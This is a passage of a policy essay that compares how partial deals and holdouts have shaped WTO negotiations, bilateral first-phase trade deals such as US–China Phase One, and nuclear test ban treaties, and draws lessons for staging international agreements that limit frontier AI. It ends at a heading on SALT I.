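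Ministers also had to decide whether to extend a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. WTO members had adopted it in 1998 and renewed it repeatedly, but had never settled exactly what it covered. It probably applied to downloaded books and possibly to streamed films. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while several developing countries wanted to keep the option of imposing duties. A draft decision offered extensions of four to six years. *Trade talks stall amid US-India split over e-commerce*, a Reuters report from the conference carried by Dairy News Australia, describes efforts to reconcile the US and Indian positions. Brazil was demanding progress on agriculture in return.

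Some developing countries tied the e-commerce moratorium to a second one, under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). The second moratorium barred complaints against governments that had broken no rule but had deprived another member of benefits it expected, for example by controlling the price of patented medicines. In return for accepting a longer ban on digital duties, these countries wanted equally long protection from such complaints. This was an ordinary exchange of concessions, and members had extended the two moratoria together at earlier conferences.

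The third decision was a plan for talks on reforming the WTO. Ministers agreed on what the talks should cover, but formal adoption depended on a deal on digital duties. When that deal failed, the reform plan and the TRIPS moratorium failed too. All three decisions went back to the WTO's General Council, where ambassadors meet between ministerial conferences.

Only the link between the two moratoria offered each side something it wanted from the other. Withholding the reform plan was a weak threat against a government like India, which disagreed with the United States over digital duties and was in no hurry to change how the WTO makes decisions. At most, this condition could hold up a text that ministers had already settled. Here the leverage argument depends on whether the opponent wants what the government is withholding.

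The conference was also badly organized for a last-minute exchange of concessions. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) quotes a paper in which Cameroon noted that most ministers had gone home before the decision-making phase began, as they had at the three previous conferences. Officials who stay behind may have instructions on each subject but no authority to concede on one in return for a gain on another.

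The reform talks went ahead anyway. In June 2026, members appointed ambassadors to lead discussions under four headings, including decision-making and development. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the moratorium was still lapsed after the council's October meeting. Tying reform to the digital decision had delayed reform without saving the moratorium.

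### Applying an agreement without permission

Sixty-six WTO members announced at the Yaoundé conference that they would apply their own e-commerce agreement while still trying to add it to WTO rules. The agreement covers electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, among other subjects. It also keeps digital trade among its participants free of customs duties. Policy Circle's *WTO e-commerce deal leaves India with hard choices* distinguishes this from a duty-free rule for the whole WTO.

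This promise became more valuable when the moratorium ended. Under the moratorium, every member had promised not to charge duties, so exporters gained no extra protection from duties if their government joined the agreement. Now participants guarantee duty-free treatment only to one another. But outsiders will probably still feel little pressure to join unless participants start charging duties on their digital products, and those duties could be difficult to collect.

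Other members soon questioned whether the participants could use the WTO's institutions to run the agreement. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, agreed to act as its depositary, the official who receives and records ratifications. The participants also wanted help from the WTO's staff, including with disputes. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), Pakistan said in July that it had no problem with the agreement's content but objected to these arrangements because members had not approved them. India warned that the arrangements could set a precedent. Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and that WTO rules did not forbid it, but urged the participants to settle the matter with the other members.

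The participants circulated written answers to India's questions in September, but the dispute continued. At the General Council meeting on October 5–6, the United States argued that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary for an agreement that members had not accepted into WTO rules. The European Union disagreed, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports. The blog counted 67 participants, or 40% of the membership, although the trade news service Borderlex had referred to 72 signatories in September.

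The American position is awkward because the United States also wants to make it easier to add plurilateral agreements to WTO rules. In March, the South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) listed the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom among the members that wanted both the investment and the e-commerce agreements to proceed. A country can favor changing a rule and still object when others bypass it, but the dispute shows that even supporters of plurilateral agreements may not trust one another's workarounds.

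If the interim arrangements work, they will also reduce the leverage India gets from its veto, because the participants would offer fewer concessions for India's consent if they could already apply most of the agreement without it. This may be one reason India and Pakistan challenged the use of the director-general and the staff.

### India's objection and the supporters' reply

India argues that the WTO has no mandate to negotiate on investment as a separate subject. Modern Diplomacy's *Understanding India’s Opposition to the IFDA Investment Deal at the WTO* traces this argument to 2004, when members dropped investment from the Doha round. In India's view, a group of members cannot bring back a subject that the whole membership removed. Third World Network, which is sympathetic to India, described the attempt to add the investment agreement to WTO rules as a contest between India and a "brute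 majority".

India also shares the broader concern of the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group that plurilateral agreements erode the single undertaking and divide the membership into tiers. Outsiders lose leverage if governments that want rules on investment or digital trade can make them in a smaller group, because those governments no longer have to offer anything on farm subsidies in return. Outsiders may also have to accept the rules later. Developing countries that ignored the Tokyo Round codes in 1979 had to accept revised versions of five of them in 1995, after early signatories had shaped the text.

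India is less isolated on these principles than its lone objection in Yaoundé suggests. In a paper circulated on October 16, the ACP Group insisted that plurilateral agreements must cover only subjects within the WTO's mandate and rejected the idea that they are a fallback when consensus fails. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that 40 of the group's 64 members have nevertheless joined the investment agreement, and calls this inconsistent. But a government can want one agreement and still fear a general procedure that stronger countries might use for others.

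Supporters reply that members decide the WTO's mandate and can change it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How India Disrupts and Navigates the WTO* notes that the parties to the procurement agreement have modified it without facing similar objections, and that few members want to return to broad negotiating rounds. This reply answers the legal argument better than the argument about leverage. The procurement agreement was already on the list when the WTO began, so its parties did not need a new consensus to add it. India could also accept that members can change the mandate and still refuse to consent to the change.

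Others say that India would give up very little. In *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026) point out that the investment agreement leaves out market access and investment protection, where governments most want to keep their freedom. They suggest that India lift its veto in return for a declaration with safeguards, or join the agreement and help shape it. In *India’s WTO Paradox*, Mehta (2026) adds that India is already making similar administrative reforms at home and has signed bilateral trade deals with modern rules on investment and digital trade.

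If the agreement asks so little of India, India gains little protection by blocking it. But an agreement that makes such light demands on outsiders is also less urgent, because the 131 participants can simplify their own procedures without anyone's permission. Without the agreement, they would lose the WTO's formal backing and perhaps some help with implementation, but most of the benefit would come from their own reforms. The main thing at stake may be the precedent, which would matter more if a later agreement imposed burdens on outsiders.

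*Plurilateral agreements could unlock WTO negotiations* (2026), from Sweden's trade agency, the National Board of Trade, argues that letting willing members go ahead inside the WTO gives them less reason to write new rules elsewhere. Many supporters would still prefer agreements that bind everyone and see plurilateral ones as a way to build confidence first. The Doha record gives India reasonable grounds to doubt that this will work, since members neglected its demand for a permanent solution on food stocks after its partners had obtained what they wanted.

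The same complaint came up in the reform talks, where several members blamed unfulfilled mandates for a lack of trust, Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO*. The ambassador leading the discussion said that no member was questioning consensus itself. Some proposed requiring a government that objects to a decision to explain why in writing or show that the decision would cause it material harm. Such a rule might discourage members from blocking a text to gain leverage on an unrelated issue, but adopting it would require the consent of the governments that use this tactic.

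### Did the pressure move India?

On September 16, 2026, India circulated guiding principles for accepting plurilateral agreements into the WTO. Mehta summarizes them as openness to new members, respect for the most-favoured-nation rule, protection of the WTO's resources, and safeguards for countries that do not take part. The concern about resources is practical, as smaller delegations complained in October that they could not keep up with the number of reform meetings.

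Mehta calls the paper a "calibrated shift" and attributes it to India's growing isolation, even among developing countries. Some evidence supports this. In December 2025, India was still repeating its complete opposition. At the Yaoundé conference, where Türkiye's change of mind had left India alone in its opposition, it first suggested that it might relax its position. The investment agreement's supporters include 94 developing economies, 29 of them among the least developed, so India can't easily present its veto as a defense of poorer countries.

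The number of participants rose only from 129 to 131 between March and October. If the agreement put pressure on India, the loss of its last ally probably mattered more than the size of the majority, because a veto is much easier to defend when even one other government shares the blame.

Other explanations also fit the timing. India published its principles three days after a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, and after bilateral talks with China, which supports plurilateral agreements. The summit declaration called for finding ways to bring such agreements into the WTO. India may have moved to keep good relations with its partners or to make the summit a success. Its isolation could still have played a part, because China and other supporters could use the meeting to press India on the subject. But if these other motives mattered, India's paper is weaker evidence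 that plurilateral agreements attract holdouts by themselves.

Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or mainly wants to appear more conciliatory. India did not say what the safeguards would be or promise to accept the investment agreement once members had settled them. It also submitted its paper as part of the wider reform talks. Members may therefore have to turn the principles into rules, finish a reform package and then decide on the investment agreement, all by consensus, which would let India block any of these steps.

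That process could take years. Members hope the reform talks will produce some result at their next ministerial conference, due in 2028, but Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) said in late October that the talks might not be making any progress. By then, the investment agreement's supporters had asked twelve times to add it to WTO rules, without success. On November 30, Okonjo-Iweala said that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

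The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026), published during the Yaoundé conference, offers a more cynical explanation. It argues that India mainly wants to counter China and may also be seeking leverage in other disputes. The dispute over public food stocks is a likely one. When India held back the Trade Facilitation Agreement in 2014, it won better protection for its food programs within four months. But its opposition to the investment agreement, which supporters first tried to add to WTO rules in early 2024, has so far brought no comparable concession. The participants can make most of the investment reforms without India, so they have less reason to offer concessions in return for its consent.

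The principles so far show a change in what India is willing to discuss. A decision to let the investment agreement into Annex 4 before members complete the rest of the reform package would be stronger evidence, because India would be giving up something it could have kept. A draft of the safeguards with a deadline would be weaker evidence than that, but stronger than a list of principles.

India's insistence on the most-favoured-nation rule also limits how far plurilateral agreements could spread. The United States wants to reform that rule, but on October 2 Goyal told G20 trade ministers that India could not support making most-favoured-nation treatment conditional on obligations chosen by only some members, according to webindia123's *India cannot support making MFN conditional on obligations* (2026). The threat of losing this treatment from the United States and Europe made five of the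 1979 codes universal. India's condition may therefore make it easier to add open agreements to WTO rules while ruling out the pressure most likely to make them universal.

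## Bilateral early harvests and first-phase deals

Two governments can begin with a small trade deal and promise each other a full agreement later. No other WTO member has to consent to the next step, so these deals are a simpler test of the arguments about leverage and momentum than WTO-wide negotiations. The best-known early example is between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which negotiated as a group of ten.

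| First deal | Settled at once | Left for later | Full agreement by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN–China (2004) | Tariffs on farm and fish products | Other goods, services, investment | Yes: goods in 11 months, services in 3 years, investment in under 6 |
| India–Thailand (2004) | Tariffs on 82 products | Other goods, services, investment | No, after 22 years |
| China–Pakistan (2006) | Tariffs on selected goods | Most other goods | Yes, within a year |
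| Mainland China–Taiwan (2010) | Tariffs on about 800 products, some services | Most goods and services | No, after 16 years |
| US–Japan (2019) | Farm tariffs, some industrial tariffs, digital trade | Cars, most services, investment | No, after 7 years |
| US–China Phase One (2020) | Purchases, patents and trade secrets, some market access | Subsidies and most other industrial policy | No, after almost 7 years |
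| India–Australia (2022) | Tariffs on most goods, some services | Investment, wider coverage of goods and services | Not yet, after more than 4 years |

A full agreement followed in two of the seven cases, and both times negotiators signed its main part within a year. The other five pairs of governments are still without one after four to 22 years. One of these pairs is India and Australia, whose 2022 deal Prime Minister Modi says doubled Indian exports to Australia (ANI, *PM Modi at India-Australia CEO Forum*, 2026). In October 2026, their trade ministers were discussing how to speed up talks on a full agreement, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal pushes UK, Australia trade ties at G20* (2026).

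Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Two successes in seven would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 71% even if the cases were a random sample, and they are not. Governments choose a first step when a full agreement looks difficult, which lowers the rate. People also tend to forget a first step once a full agreement has replaced it, and to remember one that had no successor, such as "Phase One". The table shows that a first deal neither guarantees nor rules out a full one, but not what would have happened without the first deal.

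India's other negotiations offer a rough comparison. In 2003, India and ASEAN signed a *Framework Agreement on Comprehensive Economic Cooperation* that included an early harvest list. They later dropped the early harvest because they could not agree on which goods qualified, but their full goods agreement still took effect in 2010. India's comprehensive agreement with the United Kingdom, which had no early harvest, has been in force since July 2026. So India completed two agreements without a first step and has yet to complete the two that had one. This may suggest that first steps block fuller agreements, although the ASEAN agreement also covers Thailand and so reduced the need for a separate India-Thailand agreement.

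Taiwan's case shows that a generous first deal can fail to win support at home. In that deal, Beijing cut tariffs on about twice as many products as Taipei did. The two sides signed a services agreement in 2013. Students who feared dependence on the mainland occupied Taiwan's legislature in 2014, and the legislature never ratified the agreement. In 2024, Beijing suspended its tariff cuts on more than 140 of the products covered by the first deal.

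### ASEAN and China: the full agreement came first

ASEAN and Chinese leaders decided in November 2001 to create a free trade area within ten years. Their *Framework Agreement on Comprehensive Economic Co-operation* (2002) recorded this decision, along with provision for an early harvest and extra flexibility for Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. It also set a June 2004 deadline for finishing the main agreement on goods.

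The early harvest covered live animals, meat, fish, dairy products, vegetables, fruit and nuts. The governments still had to settle its details after signing the framework, and their economic ministers amended it in October 2003. Tariff cuts began in January 2004. ASEAN and China adopted the *Agreement on Trade in Goods* (2004) that November, five months late.

The order of events suggests that the early harvest played a small part in bringing about the full agreement. The governments had committed themselves to that agreement, with dates, more than a year before they cut any tariffs. Exporters then had only 11 months to benefit from the cuts and lobby for more. Hing (2006), reviewing the early harvest for a Cambodian research institute, still found little research on what the free trade area would mean for Cambodia.

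The early harvest may have helped by reassuring ASEAN governments, some of which feared Chinese competition after China joined the WTO in 2001. China opened its farm market first, which gave them an early gain. Some producers lost out, however. Thailand and China had freed their trade in fruit and vegetables even earlier, in October 2003, and Thai garlic growers soon complained about cheap imports. The governments still signed the goods agreement, probably because they had already decided to.

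A timetable alone does not explain the success, since governments can set the same deadline in two agreements and intend to meet only one. India and Thailand also aimed for free trade in goods by 2010, and missed the target. After their early harvest began, Thai exports of the listed products grew faster than India's, and Indian manufacturers turned against a wider deal.

### Phase One: what the United States and China settled

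The United States began its dispute with China over industrial policy in 2017, when it opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. It objected mainly to state subsidies, pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, and theft of trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), the United States imposed tariffs of 7.5% to 25% on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China answered with tariffs on $110 billion of American goods.

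The United States and China first tried to settle their whole trade dispute. In May 2019, the United States raised its tariffs because it saw little progress and thought China had retreated from some of its commitments, according to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025). In December, the two governments agreed on a narrower deal, which they signed in January 2020 and called Phase One because more phases were supposed to follow.

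China promised to protect trade secrets better, to stop forcing foreign firms to transfer technology, and to open its farm and financial markets further. In return, the United States halved a 15% tariff on one group of products and suspended a planned 15% tariff on another, but kept most of its other tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts believe Chinese negotiators had pushed most of the original complaints into future talks.

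China also promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), the economist Chad Bown calculates that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy in total, or 57%. China bought $13.6 billion less than if it had repeated its 2017 purchases in both years.

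| Sector | Extra purchases promised ($ billion) | Share of full commitment met | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 77.7 | 59% | Carmakers had moved production; Boeing's 737 MAX was out of service |
| Energy | 52.4 | 37% | American exporters lacked capacity |
| Services | 37.9 | 52% | The pandemic stopped most travel |
| Agriculture | 32.0 | 83% | Soybean sales recovered but missed a higher target |
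| All | 200.0 | 57% | |

USTR gives larger totals, reporting that China promised to buy more than $535 billion and fell short by more than $217 billion. On those figures, China bought about 59% of what it promised, which is close to the share in the other account.

A small first step builds trust only if a partner acting in good faith can complete it, and the purchase targets were badly designed for that purpose. American energy companies had told the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not supply enough to meet the energy target. Travel had made up more than half of US services exports to China, and it fell by 90% that year. Even a Chinese government determined to comply would have missed these targets, so missing them revealed little about whether China would keep its promises.

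The other promises were better tests, but the two governments disagree about the results. In October 2025, USTR opened an investigation into whether China had broken its commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the following February that China had upheld the spirit of the agreement. The deal had created a group to meet every six months on unresolved subjects and a 90-day dispute procedure, after which either side could retaliate, but neither provided a neutral judge of compliance.

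### Why no second phase came

The leverage argument does not explain the missing second phase well. The United States still had most of its tariffs to trade away, and in 2024 it added tariffs of 25% to 100% on some products, including electric vehicles and semiconductors. Yet China did not agree to dismantle its industrial policies. In the two-issue example, the United States had held back a large part of X, but China seems to have thought it would lose even more by accepting Y.

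The failure in May 2019 supports the same conclusion. If the governments could not reach a broad agreement then, while tariff pressure was rising, Phase One probably did not displace one seven months later and may have been the only deal available.

There is some evidence that the deal satisfied American demand for action. Bown considers agriculture the most politically important part of the deal for the Trump administration, which published a report praising the recovery in farm sales just before the 2020 election. Farm exporters had received much of what they wanted, while the companies most worried about subsidies had not. Some observers thought China had similarly used the purchases to avoid addressing the original complaints. But the demand did not disappear, since the next administration kept most of the tariffs and some members of Congress wanted to raise them.

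Phase One did stop the tariffs from escalating, which was valuable in itself. Bown also estimates that US exports to China in 2018–21 were 19% lower than they would have been without the trade war and the deal. He assumes that US exports would otherwise have kept pace with China's imports of the same products from the whole world. The estimate does not separate the deal's effect from that of the earlier tariffs, so it cannot show that the deal itself did harm.

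The latest talks are closer to a new first phase than to a second one. After the September 2026 summit, each government proposed tariff cuts on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods, from American corn to Chinese toys, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree tariff cuts on $76b of goods* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). These cuts would not address the subsidies that started the dispute. The package was still unfinished in November, when China extended the two countries' trade truce to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still described it as unfinished after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The agricultural working group of the new China-US Board of Trade held its first meeting in Beijing that month, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US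 Board of Trade* (2026).

### A rule against unfinished deals

Article XXIV of the GATT is meant to stop governments from using a promise of free trade to excuse a small preferential deal. It allows an exception to the most-favoured-nation rule for free trade areas and for customs unions, whose members also charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Members of both must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them. Governments can start with an interim agreement, but it must include a plan and schedule for completing the area or union within a reasonable time.

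In 1994, the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXIV* tightened the rule by setting ten years as the normal limit and giving other members a way to enforce it. If an interim agreement has no plan and schedule, the working party examining it must recommend one. The parties may not keep the agreement in force if they refuse to change it accordingly.

Governments avoided this by not calling their agreements interim. After 1995, they notified some 300 agreements to the WTO and declared none of them interim, although nearly all took years to phase in. If a government describes its agreement as complete, other members can make recommendations but cannot require changes. The ambiguity is older than the WTO. In GATT records published by the WTO, a spokesman for Spain and the European Free Trade Association defended their agreement partly by arguing that the borderline between interim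 and complete agreements was "not quite distinct".

In 2006, WTO members adopted a new review procedure that does not mention interim agreements. A committee now discusses each agreement at a single meeting, using a factual report from the WTO's staff, and no longer judges whether the agreement meets the rules. However, the staff read the remaining requirements strictly. A plan has to specify which tariffs will fall, by how much and when, so when southern African governments promised only to review their sugar trade after 2012, the staff counted sugar as excluded from their agreement.

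The political scientist Kerry Chase, who studied the origins of Article XXIV in US archives, concludes that the article has not worked well. Members can still bring legal complaints, but few want to invite scrutiny of their own deals. Freund and Ornelas (2009) calculated that the average WTO member had agreements with more than 15 countries. Developing countries can also use a looser exception for deals among themselves, as ASEAN and China did. The US–Japan deal of 2019 left the removal of American car tariffs to future negotiations without setting a date, and no WTO member filed a complaint. Other members had the right to insist on a schedule but little reason to do so, and the two governments chose not to finish the agreement even though they could have.

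### Do preferential deals slow wider tariff cuts?

Economists have much better data on the related question of how a preferential deal changes the tariffs a country charges countries outside it. A government sets thousands of tariffs, and its preferential deals affect some products more than others, so researchers can use the less affected products to estimate what would have happened without the deals.

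Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, used detailed US tariff data to show that the tariff cuts the United States made for all countries in the Uruguay Round were smaller on goods it imported under preferential deals than on similar goods it did not. Limão's review *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization* reports the same pattern for the European Union, from work with a colleague. In both cases, the preferential deals seem to have slowed wider cuts.

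In Latin America, the effect went the other way. *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) compared the tariffs that ten countries charged their partners in each industry with those they charged everyone else from 1990 to 2001. When a country cut its tariff for a partner, it tended to cut the general tariff in that industry afterwards, especially if the partner was an important supplier. This did not happen in customs unions, although they did not become more protectionist toward outsiders either, according to a VoxEU column on the research.

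One reason for the difference is that governments wanted different things from their deals. In *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block for Multilateral Liberalization?*, Limão models a country that grants low tariffs in return for cooperation on other matters, such as labor standards or patents. Suppose the United States charges a general tariff of 10% on shirts but lets a partner sell them duty-free in return for enforcing American patents. If it cuts the general tariff to 4%, the partner's advantage shrinks from ten points to four, so the partner has less to lose by not enforcing the patents. The United States therefore has a reason to keep the general tariff high.

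*Preferential trade agreements*, a thesis on US imports, found the slowing effect only for goods that received full preference. This fits Limão's explanation. If a partner still pays some tariff, the United States can lower that tariff along with the one it charges other countries and preserve the gap between them. Once the partner's tariff is zero, any cut to the tariff on other countries narrows the gap.

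Latin American governments had a different incentive because they began with higher tariffs and could lose more from trade diversion. In the earlier example of a machine, buyers at first pay 13 for the outside firm's machine, but 3 of that is a tariff that goes to their own government, so the machine costs the country 10. Once the partner's firm wins the sale, the machine costs the country 11. If the government then cuts the general tariff from 3 to 0.9, the outside firm wins the sale back at 10.9, and the machine again costs the country 10.

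As in Krishna's model, the partner's firm would lose from this cut. But in a free trade area the importing country sets its own general tariff and can ignore a foreign firm's complaints, whereas in a customs union the partner's government has a say in the common tariff and can defend its firm. This probably helps explain why Estevadeordal and colleagues found no effect in customs unions.

The studies also measured different decisions. The Latin American countries could cut the tariffs they charged in practice whenever they liked. The United States and the European Union were bargaining over legal tariff ceilings in a round of talks, and each wanted concessions in return. A study of voluntary cuts may therefore provide little evidence about how an early deal would affect a negotiation.

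None of these results shows that preferential deals can prevent a wider agreement. The Uruguay Round succeeded, and the American and European results concern how deeply governments cut some tariffs within it. Comparisons between products would also not detect an effect on all products at once. If a bilateral deal made a government lose interest in the WTO, its cuts would shrink on all goods, and the gap between affected and unaffected goods might not change.

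The American and European results suggest that an early deal is most likely to get in the way of a comprehensive one when its value to one party depends on others not having the same thing. A government that offered a few partners privileged access to advanced chips in return for safety commitments would have a similar reason to keep that access scarce.

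## Where AI safety differs from trade, and what arms control and ozone treaties add

Most of the evidence so far comes from trade, but limits on frontier AI differ from tariff cuts in ways that affect how much of it applies. Some differences make it riskier to settle easy issues early, while others make it riskier to wait. Treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer have more in common with an AI accord, so they are a useful check on the trade evidence.

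### Five differences from trade

Governments can halve a tariff, or cut tariffs on only half of all products, and exporters gain from each partial cut. Some AI limits can be divided in the same way. Suppose five countries each have one developer, and each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 41%. If four of the countries stop their developers, the chance falls to 10%, so most of the reduction in risk comes before the last country joins.

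But suppose instead that any system above a certain level of capability would cause the disaster, and every developer will eventually reach that level. If four countries stop, they only delay the disaster until the fifth gets there. Governments therefore need every country's consent, and may have to offer everything they have to get the last one's, which strengthens the leverage argument. The momentum argument is weaker in this case, because in Lockwood and Thomas's model small irreversible steps fail when most of the benefit comes with the last one.

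Countries that don't join an AI limit may also gain from it. A trade deal usually benefits its members even if others don't join, and exporters outside it lobby for their countries to join. But a developer outside an AI limit would lobby its government to stay out. Members would need to reserve chips or market access to offer in return for joining, which also supports the leverage argument.

Violations are much easier to detect in trade than in AI. Exporters notice an illegal tariff when they have to pay it, but a government could secretly break a limit on AI training inside a closed data center. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to those on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union,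 a party to it, kept a weapons program secret until defectors exposed it. But Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that AI inspections could require outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which neither the United States nor China is now willing to allow.

Because limits on AI are hard to verify, a promise without inspections would build little trust, which weakens the argument that early deals create momentum. The argument is stronger for deals that include inspections, since a first deal that created a working inspection procedure would be more valuable than its equivalent in trade.

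Waiting also does less harm in trade negotiations. Farm subsidies were much the same problem in 2025 as in 2001, while AI capabilities change within months. Suppose an AI agreement loses 30% of its value with each year of delay, instead of the 10% in the earlier example with issues X and Y. Even a package certain to succeed in two years would then be worth only 5.9 today, less than the 7 from settling X now. Leicht adds that governments' views of AI change while they negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation, but once AI became politically important, leaders reopened earlier compromises and the law almost failed.

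This is a strong reason not to wait for a package. It supports the momentum argument less, because trust also takes time to build, and a first deal would have to lead to a second before the technology made both obsolete.

Finally, few states have frontier AI, so an AI accord needs agreement from far fewer governments than a WTO deal does. If each party has a 1% chance of objecting, as in the earlier WTO example, a text passes 95% of the time among five parties, compared with 19% across the WTO. A full package is easier to finish in a small group, which strengthens the leverage argument for holding out for one. But an AI power is far more likely to object to a costly limit than a typical WTO member is. If two governments decide independently, each must be more than 76% likely to accept the package for waiting to be better than settling X now.

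Nuclear arms control has involved most of the same conditions, with few parties, secretive programs and outsiders that could gain from other countries' restraint.

### The test ban that moved underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958, amid worldwide alarm about radioactive fallout. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, outer space and underwater but allows them underground. Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, a set of articles for the treaty's tenth anniversary, includes a count by Frank Barnaby, who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

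| Tests | July 1945 to August 1963 | August 1963 to July 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet Union and Britain, in the atmosphere | 375 | 0 |
| US, Soviet Union and Britain, underground or underwater | 116 | 384 |
| France and China, in the atmosphere | 4 | 43 |
| France and China, underground or underwater | 4 | 10 |
| All | 499 | 437 |

The three original parties tested about 38 times a year after the treaty, up from 27 before. The earlier average includes years when they had few weapons and a moratorium in 1959–60, so the rise doesn't show that the treaty increased testing. But the treaty clearly did not stop them from developing new weapons. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere. The original parties tolerated this, probably because they were so far ahead. An AI limit could likewise last while some countries stayed out, if its members had a large enough lead.

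Governments opened a comprehensive nuclear test ban for signature only in September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban of 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in the treaty have to ratify it. The United States, Russia and China are among those refusing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, considers all the signatories compliant in *30 years later* (2026). Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

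Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that the partial ban was one reason a comprehensive ban took another 33 years. Campaigners had wanted to end all tests, but had won public support mainly by warning about fallout. Once testing moved underground, Johnson writes, much of the driving force for a full ban "was dissipated". People who had mainly worried about strontium in their children's teeth had got what they wanted, like the competitive industries that no longer needed a full trade round.

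American opinion did change sharply. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conferences had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 delegates came in the spring of 1964. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also mentions exhaustion, better relations with Moscow and the Vietnam War as reasons for the movement's decline. Vietnam can't explain the student group's collapse, because the United States sent large combat forces only in 1965. The end of the Cuban missile crisis is harder to rule out, since it would have reduced fear of war even without a treaty.

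The other explanation is that a full ban was already out of reach in 1963. Instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Burr and Montford (2003) trace the dispute through declassified records in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. American officials first wanted about 20 inspections a year and later thought eight to ten would be enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

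The remaining gap looks small enough for a compromise, but the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Khrushchev suspected spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing no matter how much inspectors could see, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate. Verification was a real problem, but it also gave people who wanted more tests a respectable reason to oppose a ban.

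The Soviet Union had also rejected a partial test ban three times between 1959 and 1962, and its refusals did not produce a full one. This is unusually direct evidence of what would have happened without the partial ban, and it suggests that the ban agreed in 1963 did very little to displace a full one.

The drawback of the 1963 test ban probably appeared later. Barnaby noted that in the ten years after 1963 there were no substantial negotiations on underground tests, although detection had improved so much that verification was no longer a serious political barrier. Governments might have returned to the subject under more public pressure. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

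The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to a comprehensive test ban in talks with Britain from 1977 to 1980. The Soviet Union moved toward the Western position on verification and offered to suspend nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as large excavations. Opponents in Washington then argued that weapons laboratories needed tests to check that existing bombs still worked. President Carter reduced his proposed ban from five years to three and agreed to allow very small explosions, which satisfied nobody. Johnson describes these as years of little public interest in nuclear issues, so Carter had little public support to counter the laboratories. But public pressure might not have been enough. Huge protests in the 1980s did not produce a test ban while the Cold War lasted, though they were aimed mainly at missiles.

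The partial ban also did some good for later agreements. Barnaby doubted that governments would have negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without it. That treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. According to Johnson, that decision gave countries without nuclear weapons unprecedented leverage over those with them, just as negotiators were working on the comprehensive ban. The partial ban may therefore have reduced the chance of a full ban in the 1970s and raised it in the 1990s. The earlier effect would matter more for AI because the technology changes so fast.

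Even if the partial ban did delay a full one, signing it was probably right. By 1970, deposits of radioactive strontium had fallen to 5% of their 1963 level. Without the treaty, governments would have stayed under pressure, but only because the fallout would have remained in the air.

An early AI deal could have a similar effect if it dealt only with visible harms. For example, if governments stopped most AI-assisted cyberattacks, they might lose public support for rules to prevent a loss of control over AI, which nobody had yet experienced.

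### SALT I: a freeze with an end date

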